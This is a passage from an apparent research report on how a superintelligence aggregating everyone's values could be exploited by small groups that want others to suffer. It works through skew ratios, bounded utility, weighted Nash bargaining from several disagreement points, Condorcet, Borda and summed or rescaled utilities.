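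One of the survey's authors warned in *The psychology of population ethics* against taking such answers at face value. Most participants had never thought about these questions, their answers were often inconsistent and varied with the wording, and some changed their minds after reasoning more carefully. People answering an online survey also cannot imagine the worst a superintelligence could do.

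Some people also refuse to trade at all, which an average doesn't show. In one online discussion among people interested in effective altruism, some said that no amount of extreme happiness could make up for even a one-in-a-googol (1 in 10^100) chance of one minute in lava. No finite k fits that answer. It also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that some risk of the worst outcome is small enough to be worth taking for the best.

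Several philosophers come close to this position. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, cites Karl Popper's view that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. It also cites Derek Parfit's "Claim about Compensation", on which pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain is another's. These are mainly claims about what people owe one another, so they don't settle what risks people would take with their own futures. For example, someone who agrees with Popper may still drive to a party despite a small risk of dying painfully on the way.

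In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) gives a draft estimate that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty between moral theories.

Multiplying each of these weights by the amount of suffering a given stock of resources can produce for each unit of happiness it could have produced gives a skew ratio. Shulman expects that the same resources can produce equal amounts of suffering and happiness, and the table assumes this.

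| Basis for the weight | k, if pain and pleasure are equally cheap | Most that spoilers with 1% of the votes can extract |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2% |
| Average answers in the survey by Caviola and colleagues | 1.5 to 3 | 2.5% to 4% |
| MacAskill's estimate | 4 to 10 | 5% to 11% |
| Yudkowsky's illustration | 100 | everything |

If producing suffering took a tenth of the resources needed to produce as much happiness, each k would be ten times larger, and MacAskill's upper figure would reach 100. A moderate moral view and a moderate difference in the resources needed would therefore be enough to reach Yudkowsky's number, though there is no direct evidence for that difference.

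### A ceiling on good things

Much larger skew ratios can come from how value grows with scale. On an unbounded, linear view, doubling the resources put to the best use always doubles their value. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how strange this can look by describing a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in and around our solar system. Someone with a linear view would prefer a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of this utopia.

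A ceiling on value avoids the gamble. If the common-sense utopia already gets 80% of the way to the ceiling, a tiny chance of the remaining 20% is no reason to risk it. What this does to k depends on whether there is also a floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the possibilities with invented figures:

| Outcome | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
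| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the utility function has no bounds, k is 1 here, because the reachable universe is finite and limits the good and the bad equally. The skew of 10,000 appears when only the good side is bounded, because galaxies beyond the first solar system can then add little good but still a great deal of suffering.

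On such a view, k depends on how much there is to control. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone whose utility function is bounded above but not below, that discovery would have made the worst possible future vastly worse and the best one hardly any better.

The result also depends on how a view combines good and bad things. One method subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this odd because, if a future held millions of galaxies of good and bad in exact balance, adding one happy solar system would take it from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. They prefer to apply the ceiling only to the good things, total the bad things separately, and then add the two results. Under that method, a single star system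 of suffering among about 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars could keep an otherwise perfect future from getting halfway to the ideal.

If one star system of suffering is worth −0.5 and badness grows in proportion to the number of stars, turning every reachable star to suffering is worth −5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. That would make k hundreds of billions of times larger than a lone spoiler among eight billion people would need to take the whole future, so the rarity of spoilers would no longer protect anyone.

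Few people can really have preferences like that. An agent with this k would choose extinction over a future that was otherwise perfect but carried a one-in-a-billion-billion risk of the worst outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that views with no floor, or a very low one, may favour extinction. Anyone who accepts the ceiling and rejects the floor but still hopes humanity will spread through the galaxy probably has a smaller k than their stated view implies.

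A ceiling also helps ordinary agents, because they lose little by giving resources away. In the column with a ceiling only, k is 10,000. If one person in 50,000 is a spoiler, facing the lottery lowers an ordinary agent's expected utility by about 0.2. Handing over every star except the Sun for harmless use lowers it by the same amount, since the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. The spoilers could end up with practically all the matter in reach while everyone else kept four fifths of what they wanted. If one person in 10,000 were a spoiler, ordinary agents would give up the Sun as well.

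### A floor under the worst outcome

A floor limits what spoilers can get by threatening something even worse. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the fanatics offer heretics a certain lesser punishment in place of a small chance of the maximum one. Let the heretics value the lesser punishment at −m, and let their utility never fall below −F. They gain from accepting only if −m is greater than 1 − p(1 + F), which means that

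p > (1 + m) / (1 + F).

Suppose the floor is at −1,000 and the lesser punishment is at −900. The fanatics would need more than 90% of the votes before the heretics had any reason to agree to the lesser punishment. With 1% of the votes, the worst certain punishment the fanatics could get them to accept is about −9. Roughly, a small group with a share p of the votes can push the others no more than a fraction p of the way down to the floor. If the floor is at −99 or higher, fanatics with 1% of the votes can't get the heretics to accept anything worse than nothing, though they could still extract resources.

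Cederborg accepts that his bargain would fail if the lesser punishment were already close to the worst possible, but he doesn't think it would be. The lesser punishment includes only treatment that a heretic can understand, while a superintelligence planning the maximum punishment could use anything it could invent to horrify that particular heretic. He compares this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies that humans can understand. He would bet against the restricted AI even if it started with many more tanks.

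That is a good reason to think something worse always exists, at least until the AI runs out of resources. But for the bargain to work, fanatics with 1% of the votes need a maximum punishment that the heretics consider about a hundred times as bad as the lesser one. If the heretics' utility function has a floor, an endless series of horrors, each worse than the last, could all fall between −900 and −1,000. The AI's ingenuity can't change that, because the limit comes from the heretics' preferences.

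Moorhouse and MacAskill offer Cederborg a better defence by arguing that such preferences are hard to accept. If a heretic's future stands at −900 and the floor is −1,000, the heretic should accept a coin toss in which heads improves the future to −790 and tails adds as much further suffering as the universe can hold. Tails can't take the heretic below −1,000, so the toss is worth at least −895 on average. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a terrible future could always become twice as bad, by growing larger or by containing worse suffering, and few people would want to ignore the difference.

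Removing the floor also creates a problem. Some readers of Cederborg's argument compared it to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money by claiming to have the power to do unimaginable harm. The claim is almost certainly false, but the victim multiplies the tiny probability by the enormous harm and pays. Cederborg answers that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is far larger than that. He is right about those figures, but the comparison is much fairer for a single fanatic among eight billion people. That fanatic could claim everything if the others' utilities had no floor and the AI could make things bad enough.

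A very low floor, such as −1,000,000, would still let a great many horrors count in full, and a lone fanatic among eight billion people could extract only about 0.01% of the future. But it would do little against fanatics who made up 1% of the population.

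## Nash bargaining from three disagreement points

When the skew ratio is 100, spoilers with 1% of the votes can get the whole future under a lottery parliament, but only if the bargaining goes entirely in their favor. If r is close to 1, they would accept as little as 1% of the future.

Bargaining theory has rules for choosing a point between these limits. Under the standard rule, the Nash solution, the choice depends heavily on what the parties expect to happen if they fail to agree.

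### Giving the parties unequal weights

Nash's rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. It is the only rule that meets four requirements, which *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) puts in plain words. Rescaling anyone's utility function must not change the deal. No other feasible deal may be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Bargainers with the same utility function and the same fallback must end up equally well off. Removing an option that the rule would not have picked must leave the deal unchanged.

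Because of that last requirement, the possibility of universal suffering affects the Nash solution only if the parties agree to it or it changes the disagreement point. If they agree to a harmless deal, all of a spoiler's leverage therefore comes through the disagreement point.

The original rule treats the parties as equals, which is wrong when one of them stands for 99% of the population. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. Their parties are moral theories, weighted by how likely a person thinks each one is. With people, the natural weights are shares of the population, so the rule maximises

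(ordinary agents' gain)<sup>1 − p</sup> × (spoilers' gain)<sup>p</sup>.

*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) gives a good reason to weight the parties by headcount. It proves that the weighted solutions are exactly those that come from applying the unweighted rule to copies of the two bargainers. If 99 identical ordinary agents and one spoiler maximize the product of their hundred gains, they reach the same deal as two parties with weights of 99% and 1%. A group also can't gain by splitting into identical factions, because the factions' weights add up to the group's original weight.

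Suppose the parties divide the future, with a share x going to the spoilers for harmless use, and half the future is worth half as much as the whole. Let M be the largest share that ordinary agents would rather concede than go without a deal, and m the smallest share that spoilers would accept. The ordinary agents then gain M − x, and the spoilers' gain is proportional to x − m. The weighted product is largest when these two amounts are in the ratio of the weights, which gives

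x = pM + (1 − p)m.

The settlement is therefore a weighted average of the least the spoilers would accept and the most the others would concede. A small group of spoilers ends up close to its minimum unless the others' maximum is enormous.

Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe the same rule using a lottery. Each party wins with a probability equal to its weight, and the winner chooses its favourite outcome from those that leave the other party no worse off than at the disagreement point. Anbarci and Sun prove that the weighted Nash solution is the only rule that gives each party at least its expected utility from this lottery and whose outcome doesn't change when unchosen options are removed. A spoiler who won the lottery could choose universal suffering only if the disagreement point was already that bad for everyone else.

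### What 1% of spoilers would get

Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and suggest three candidates. One is the random-dictator baseline. Another gives each party the utility of its own worst outcome, even if no single outcome is worst for everybody. The third is a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The designers of CEV would have the same choice, because the negotiations in their parliament are also imaginary.

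Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't discuss spoilers, so the shares below are this report's own calculation, which puts Yudkowsky's figures (p = 1% and k = 100) into the weighted Nash formula. The calculation first sets r just below 1, because at exactly 1 the spoilers would have two favourite outcomes and the random-dictator baseline would be ambiguous.

Under the random-dictator baseline, M is p(1 + k), or 101%, and m is p/r, or 1%, as in the lottery parliament. The spoilers' share is

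x = p²(1 + k) + p(1 − p)/r = 1.01% + 0.99% = 2%.

Without a deal, the ordinary agents expect a utility of −0.01 and the spoilers 0.01. With a deal, they get 0.98 and 0.02, so they gain 0.99 and 0.01, in proportion to their weights. Half of the spoilers' 2% matches what they already expected from the lottery, and the other half is their share of the gain from avoiding it.

If the parties start from nothing, ordinary agents would concede up to 100% of the future. Let n be the value that spoilers put on an empty future, which is about 0.01 for those who invert everybody else's utility function. They will refuse any share below n/r, so

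x = p + (1 − p)n/r = 1% + 0.98%,

which is again about 2%.

The result is very different when the disagreement point is each party's worst outcome. That outcome is worth −100 to ordinary agents and 0 to the spoilers, which is the value spoilers put on everyone else having a good future. Ordinary agents would concede 101 times the whole future if that much existed, and the spoilers would accept any share. The formula gives x = p(1 + k) = 101%, which is more than the whole future, so the spoilers get everything.

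| Disagreement point | Spoilers, r just below 1 | Spoilers, r = 0.05 | Merely different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 2% | 21% | 1% |
| Nothing | 2% | 21% | 1% |
| Each party's worst outcome | everything | everything | everything |

The claim that spoilers "can take the whole future" therefore describes the most that others would concede. Under the Nash solution, spoilers get that much from the harshest of the three disagreement points, but only about a fiftieth of the future from the other two if their harmless value is high. From either of those two points, a spoiler still gets twice the share of an agent whose values are different but not hostile.

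The formula for the worst-outcome baseline, p(1 + k), also gives the most that ordinary agents would concede in the lottery parliament. The two match because a bargain that starts from the worst outcomes leaves ordinary agents only as well off as the lottery would have, so the spoilers get the whole benefit of avoiding the lottery. This holds unless the formula gives the spoilers more than the whole future, as it does here.

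Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give a test for when a party with a tiny weight gets everything it asks for. The ratio of its weight to the other party's must exceed a threshold that depends on how far each party would fall without a deal. If spoilers make up 1%, the ratio is 1/99, or 0.0101. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the threshold is 0.0100, so Yudkowsky's figures only just pass. With the random-dictator baseline, the threshold is 99, nearly ten thousand times the actual ratio.

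### An option that nobody wants

In the last row of the table, merely different agents also get the whole future, even though they have no wish to hurt anyone and none of the bargainers wants universal suffering. The possibility of that suffering is enough to lower the ordinary agents' fallback to −100.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example about charity to show why this is unreasonable. Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether all animals matter or only humans. He has four applications:

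| Proposal | Value if all animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is plainly not a serious contender, so including it shouldn't affect the choice between the other options. Suppose Abdullah thinks the two views equally likely. Without the rat experiment, the worst outcomes on the two views are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9 over these, and their product, 45, is the highest available. Once somebody submits the rat experiment, the first view's worst outcome falls to −50. The products are now 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash, so Abdullah funds cash. Adding a proposal that neither view supports has therefore led to a worse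 choice according to the first view, which is the one that gives weight to rats.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by looking for the worst outcome only among options on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without another doing worse. When the other party is merely different, universal suffering isn't on the frontier, because an empty future would be better for ordinary agents and no worse for the other party. The ordinary agents' worst outcome is then 0, and the merely different agents get 1%.

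The remedy doesn't work against spoilers. Universal suffering is their favourite outcome, so it stays on the frontier because nobody can improve on it without making them worse off. Spoilers still get everything, which is a hundred times the share of an equally large group that is merely different, so this version of the rule rewards hostility the most.

### Skew can help or hurt the spoilers

The random-dictator and nothing baselines both give 2% partly by coincidence. With Yudkowsky's figures, the lottery is worth −0.01 to an ordinary agent, almost the same as nothing. At other skew ratios, the two baselines give very different results. The next table again uses p = 1% and r just below 1, and assumes that the spoilers invert other people's ranking of the good future, nothing and universal suffering, so that n = 1/(1 + k).

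| Skew ratio k | From the random dictator | From nothing | From the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% | everything |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.1% | everything |
| 10,000 | everything | 1% | everything |

When the disagreement point is an empty universe, a larger skew k leaves the spoilers with less. If k is 1, ordinary agents place an empty universe exactly halfway between the best and worst futures, and so do spoilers, who invert this scale. The spoilers will therefore refuse any deal that gives them less than half of the real universe. If k is 10,000, an empty universe is worth very little to them compared with universal suffering, so they will accept a very small share of the real one instead.

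This effect depends on the spoilers resenting other people's happiness. A sadist who wants suffering but doesn't mind a happy world would assign a utility of 0 to the outcome "nothing", and would get 1% from this baseline whatever the value of k.

With the random-dictator baseline, the spoilers' share rises with k, but much more slowly than the most that ordinary agents would concede. Ordinary agents would concede everything once k reached about 1/p, but spoilers get everything under the Nash solution only when k is about 1/p². If spoilers are 1% of the population, these thresholds are 99 and about 9,900. For a lone spoiler among eight billion people, they are about eight billion and 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Only utility functions that are bounded above and unbounded below seem likely to produce a k as large as the second number.

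The same reasoning makes the outcome of Cederborg's thought experiment less bad for the heretics, but it doesn't remove the danger. With k at 1,000,000, the heretics in that experiment would accept a guaranteed punishment almost as bad as −9,999. Suppose the fanatics will consider only one lesser punishment, which they find 90% as satisfying as the maximum. The Nash solution from the random-dictator baseline imposes it with certainty only if the heretics rate it at about −100 or better. If they rate it at −900, the probability is about 12%.

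The heretics would do far better if the disagreement point were an empty future. No party can end up with less expected utility than at its disagreement point, so the heretics could never agree to a guaranteed punishment that they considered worse than an empty future.

### The price of a crueller spoiler

Spoilers who care little about their own harmless projects require a much larger share of the future in exchange for not hurting everyone. If r is 0.05, the 1% chance of hurting everyone is worth as much to them as 20% of the future. Bargaining from the random-dictator baseline then gives them 20.8%, and bargaining from nothing gives them 20.6%. Their share is about 3% when r is 0.5, about half when r is 0.02, and all or nearly all of the future when r is 0.01.

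The spoilers hardly benefit from these larger shares. At r = 0.05, their fifth of the future is worth 0.0104 to them, compared with 0.01 from the lottery. Most of the concession compensates them for giving up something they value highly and everybody else dreads. The ordinary agents still do well, with a utility of 0.79 instead of −0.01.

Kaczmarek and colleagues see resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of Nash bargaining, since multiplying one party's utility function by ten doesn't change the deal. As in the lottery parliament, this stops spoilers from gaining by exaggerating their stakes, but they can still gain by caring about little except cruelty. A lower r changes the ratio between the values they put on different outcomes, and rescaling can't undo that.

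Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more cautious. They find the Nash solution somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than adding up the theories' values, but not immune. The risk of fanaticism arises when the disagreement point is terrible for the large party and only slightly bad for the small one. This fairly describes bargaining with spoilers when the disagreement point is everyone's worst outcome.

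### How partly opposed parties can trade

All these deals rely on the spoilers wanting something besides other people's misery. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) shows how much room for agreement apparent enemies can have. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

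The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones that matter least to the ecologists. They would remove most insects but keep large, majestic animals and some members of every species. Some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals that cannot suffer. If this arrangement is worth 60 to each side, both gain 10 over the race. Tomasik expects such gains whenever two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites".

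Some spoilers might accept a similar substitute. A person who enjoys the spectacle of suffering could be content with a convincing imitation, which ordinary agents would have no reason to dread. That person's r would be close to 1. An imitation could not satisfy someone who cares whether the victims really suffer.

Parties can also trade when they disagree completely on the question that matters most to them, as long as they agree about something else. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between two moral theories. Under the first, she should help create happy people, while under the second, creating people is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the donations cancel out and are worth 0 under both theories. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 under each. The Nash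 solution is to buy nets, although the fertility programme would be worth 10 under the first theory and contraception would be worth 10 under the second.

A small party can't expect to get a compromise like this for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two parties that each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, with a compromise worth 0.7 to both. If the disagreement point is set at each party's worst outcome, the Nash solution picks the compromise for certain when each party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the smaller party has a weight of 1%, it gets a one-in-thirty chance of the compromise, and otherwise the larger party gets its favourite.

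The size of the gains depends on what the parties want resources for. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case where most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

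Such gains are much smaller when both sides always want more resources and each has its own very particular use for them. The calculations with p = 1% assume such preferences, so agents whose values merely differ gain nothing by bargaining from the random-dictator baseline. They expect 1% of the future without a deal and get 1% with one. When the other party is a spoiler, the gains come entirely from avoiding harm.

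An agent may also value each additional unit of resources more the more it already has. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to this person as all of it, so they would prefer a coin toss for all of it to a guaranteed half. A spoiler with such values would reject 2% of the future, which would be worth only 0.04% as much to it as the whole, but might accept a 2% chance of the whole.

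If utility is linear in resources, the Nash solution ranks a sure 2% of the resources and a 2% chance of all of them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a weakness. Many people who split their donations between two causes would rather do that than toss a weighted coin and give everything to one. People who felt the same way about the future would have to build that caution into their utility functions before bargaining.

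### When no harmless deal exists

As in the lottery parliament, no harmless deal can benefit both sides if r is at most 1/(1 + k). With k = 100 and r = 0.005, for example, ordinary agents would have to give up 200 units of utility to raise the spoilers' utility by 1 through harmless projects, but only 101 to do so through a chance of universal suffering.

The random-dictator lottery then remains the outcome, and a superintelligence that followed the rule would have to run it, with a 1% chance of universal suffering. The worst-outcome baseline gives the same result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are only two options and the parties rank them in opposite orders, the Nash solution from the worst outcomes is the random-dictator lottery.

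When the disagreement point is an empty future, pure inverters can't force any risk of suffering on others. But they lose from every improvement on that future, so they will refuse them all. Because one refusal is enough, the future stays empty however few inverters there are. If one agent in a million is an inverter, ordinary agents would get an expected utility of 0.9999 from the lottery but 0 from bargaining with this disagreement point.

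Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the outcome of a bargain must be acceptable to every party. This requirement seems to protect everyone, but it also gives a veto to anyone who can't be satisfied by any outcome the others could tolerate.

A sadist with no harmless projects who doesn't mind other people's happiness would be less obstructive. Since this sadist is indifferent between nothing and a good future, ordinary agents could have nearly everything they wanted. But the Nash solution gives every party some gain whenever possible, and this sadist would gain only from suffering. With 1% of the weight and k = 100, these sadists would get about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of making everyone suffer.

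### Choosing the disagreement point

The designers could choose an outside point that is better than nothing. Suppose it is the comfortable, Earth-bound future that ordinary agents rate at 0.5. Spoilers who invert that scale would rate it at about 0.005. Their share of the future falls from 2% to 1% if r is close to 1, and from 21% to about 10% if r is 0.05. Pure inverters could still veto every improvement, but the result would be a future confined permanently to Earth, which is far less damaging than no future at all.

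The better the fallback is for ordinary agents, the less the spoilers can extract. But a better fallback for the majority also leaves less bargaining power to any minority whose wishes it ignores, including the vegans whom Yudkowsky hoped to protect. If the designers made the majority's favourite future the fallback, there would be nothing left to negotiate. The choice of fallback settles part of the dispute in advance, and somebody has to justify it without appealing to the bargain, which depends on it.

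*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* proposes a market-based fallback in which each party owns a share of the resources proportional to its weight and spends it as it likes. This seems fairer than a lottery for the whole future, and it works well when the parties merely want different things. But spoilers would spend their 1% on making others suffer. If the harm is proportional to the resources they use, the ordinary agents' fallback is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, the same as in the lottery.

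Kaczmarek and colleagues also use the unweighted Nash solution, since they have already accounted for each party's weight in dividing the resources. The difference from the weighted version, which they call unimportant for their purposes, is very important when there are spoilers. If one delegate represents all the ordinary agents and another represents the spoilers, the two sides divide the benefit of avoiding harm equally, and the spoilers, who are 1% of the population, get 51% of the future. If every person has a delegate, Kalai's result applies and the spoilers get 2%.

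The forum post *Gains from trade* suggests distinguishing threats from offers by reference to a default, which a threat makes worse and an offer improves on. The post doesn't settle how to set the default, but one possibility it raises is to use what would happen if an agent with exactly opposite preferences made the other party's decisions. That would remove the advantage spoilers have over agents whose preferences are merely different, but only by making everyone bargain as if the other side were a spoiler. In other models, as *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes, the parties create the disagreement point themselves by each choosing a fallback strategy.

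The outcome also depends on how many questions the parties settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but puts far more weight on extinction risk, while common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless but puts far more weight on not killing. If Jenny bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on each theory. If she bargains over them separately, each is decided by a coin toss, and the expected score is 0 on both theories.

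The same thing could happen with spoilers. If the parties settle whether anyone should suffer before they discuss how to use the galaxies, the ordinary agents have no harmless project to offer, and even spoilers with a high r will insist on their 1% chance. In Jenny's case, Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover every plan the person can choose at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, though nobody can plan an entire life at once. A superintelligence settling the whole future might not have that limit, which would favour a single bargain.

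In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked the Nash solution below a rival method that puts every theory's values on a common scale and adds them up. One reason was that the Nash solution depends on how one divides up the questions. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which method is better.

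## Majority votes and sums of utilities

A vote or a sum of utilities needs no disagreement point, because nobody has to consent to the result. Spoilers can't hold out for a better offer if the others can outvote or outweigh them.

### A majority with a faint wish

Many voting theorists think that an option should win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. This is the Condorcet criterion, and under it spoilers with 1% of the votes get nothing. Even if ordinary agents disagree about which good future is best, any good future beats universal suffering by 99 to 1, so universal suffering can't win because they split their votes.

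Cederborg has pointed out that a majority vote does not protect a minority from a hostile majority. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Each of them assigns a utility of 1 to the future with this cruelty and 0.999 to the same future without it. Each member of the minority assigns −100 to the first and 1 to the second. The cruel future beats every alternative by 51 to 49. The cruelty gains each majority member only 0.001 and loses each minority member 101, but a head-to-head vote counts only which option each person prefers.

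In ordinary politics such a weak wish would have no effect, because persecuting half the population risks a civil war. A superintelligence could carry out the persecution without burdening or endangering the majority. The example depends on near-perfect unity within the majority, since the cruel future would narrowly lose the vote if one in fifty of the 51% objected. The cruel 90% that worried Yudkowsky could still win after many more defections.

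Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a weaker criterion that takes lotteries into account. In his example, three voters are choosing a leader. Each assigns a utility of 1 to leading, 0 to being led by one of the others, and a small amount, say 0.1, to having no leader. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, so the Condorcet criterion requires it. Yet all three voters would prefer to choose the leader by an equal lottery, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1/3. Garrabrant's criterion therefore guarantees a win only to an option that beats every lottery over the candidates as well as each candidate. Having no leader loses to the equal lottery by three votes to none, so this criterion does not require it.

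The cruel future passes Garrabrant's criterion. It is the favourite of everyone in the 51% majority, so they vote down any lottery that gives some chance to anything else. The criterion helps when a majority would prefer a gamble to the Condorcet winner, but a united majority never prefers a gamble to its favourite outcome.

One suggested fix is to allow only lotteries that every voter considers at least as good as drawing one ballot at random. This would protect the 49%, but it would also bring back the random-dictator baseline, which gives spoilers their leverage.

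The lottery parliament works well with this majority. Suppose that without a deal the minority would vote for a future that the majority values at 0.5. The majority's expected utility is then 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755, so it would happily give up the cruelty for a certain 0.999. Removing the lottery stops a hostile minority, but it also lets a hostile majority do what it wants without a deal.

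### Counting places in a ranking

A vote can take some account of the minority's loss if it uses everyone's full ranking. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare this rule with the Condorcet criterion using a tennis tournament. Player A beats everybody, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Player B loses to A by two points and beats all the others in straight sets. The Condorcet criterion favours A, while the Borda rule favours B.

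Suppose the options are the cruel future, the same future without cruelty, and nothing. The 51% majority ranks the cruel future first, the 49% minority ranks it last, and both groups prefer the peaceful future to nothing. If a first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one, the peaceful future gets 51 + 98 = 149 points for every hundred voters and the cruel one gets 102, so the peaceful future wins.

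The minority's safety depends on what else is on the list. Adding 24 milder punishments can make the cruel future win by 1,326 points to 1,325, even though nobody's view of the original three options has changed. This happens if the majority ranks the punishments between the cruel future and the peaceful one, and the minority ranks them below the option of nothing but above the cruel future.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a simpler case of this problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch. If the switch can go either left or right, with the same effect, counting these as two options changes the Borda winner. They propose giving each option a weight and dividing that weight when the option is split. This works for duplicates, but two dozen different punishments aren't duplicates, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give them as a group.

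### Adding utilities in a common unit

Adding up utilities accounts for how much people gain or lose, and it easily protects the 49%. Ordinary agents also easily outweigh a few spoilers in the sum. With 99 ordinary agents whose k is 100 and one spoiler, the good future totals 99, the spoiler's harmless project totals r, which is at most 1, and universal suffering totals 99 × (−100) + 1 = −9,899.

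Universal suffering wins only if the spoiler gains more than 9,999 units from it. In general, the threshold is 99(1 + k), so a larger skew protects ordinary agents here, the opposite of its effect in the lottery parliament. A spoiler whose utility function is the negative of an ordinary agent's, in the same units, cancels out one ordinary agent, so spoilers of this kind would have to outnumber everyone else to win.

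All of this assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everybody, but utility functions have no common unit. We still often seem able to tell that something matters more to one person than to another, but an AI combining billions of people's wishes would need a precise rule for such comparisons.

Even with a correct common unit, someone with extremely strong preferences, whom philosophers call a "utility monster", could outweigh everyone else. In the example, a hostile monster needs stakes of almost 10,000 units to get universal suffering, but a monster with an r of 0.5 needs only a little over 198 to take the whole future for its harmless project. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that one might therefore rescale people's utilities out of fairness, even if some people really care more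 than others.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily large numbers can dominate a sum. A firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway with time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that the four people who live in the left room are at home. The robot gives 99% of its credence to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2 because going left saves two people on average. It gives the other 1% to a theory with an absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, which only the theory with 1% credence favors.

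Szabo and colleagues treat moral theories as voters, so their results carry over to people. They call a rule fanatical at a given share if, for any existing views and options, views with no more than that share of the weight can be added that settle the ranking by themselves. A small group that breaks a tie doesn't count. They prove that the weighted sum is fanatical at every share, however small. An agent can settle the ranking if the gap between its closest two options is larger than anything the others have at stake.

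### Rescaling everyone from 0 to 1

The obvious defence against utility monsters is to put everybody on the same scale. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. The rule scales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up everyone's scaled utilities for each option. This prevents anyone from gaining by having enormous utilities.

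On this scale an ordinary agent with k = 100 puts 1 on the good future, 0 on universal suffering, and 100/101, or about 0.99, on nothing and on anybody else's harmless project. These are the totals for 99 such agents and one other:

| Outcome | The other is merely different | The other is a spoiler, r = 0.05 | The other is a spoiler, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 99.00 | **99.00** | 99.00 |
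| Nothing | 98.02 | 98.03 | 98.03 |
| The other agent's harmless project | **99.02** | 98.07 | **99.01** |
| Universal suffering | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When utilities are summed, one agent with merely different values takes the whole future from the other 99. Each ordinary agent's scale has 101 units, and 100 of them measure how much worse universal suffering is than nothing. Only one unit is left for the difference between nothing and the good future, so the 99 together put less than one full vote behind the future they want.

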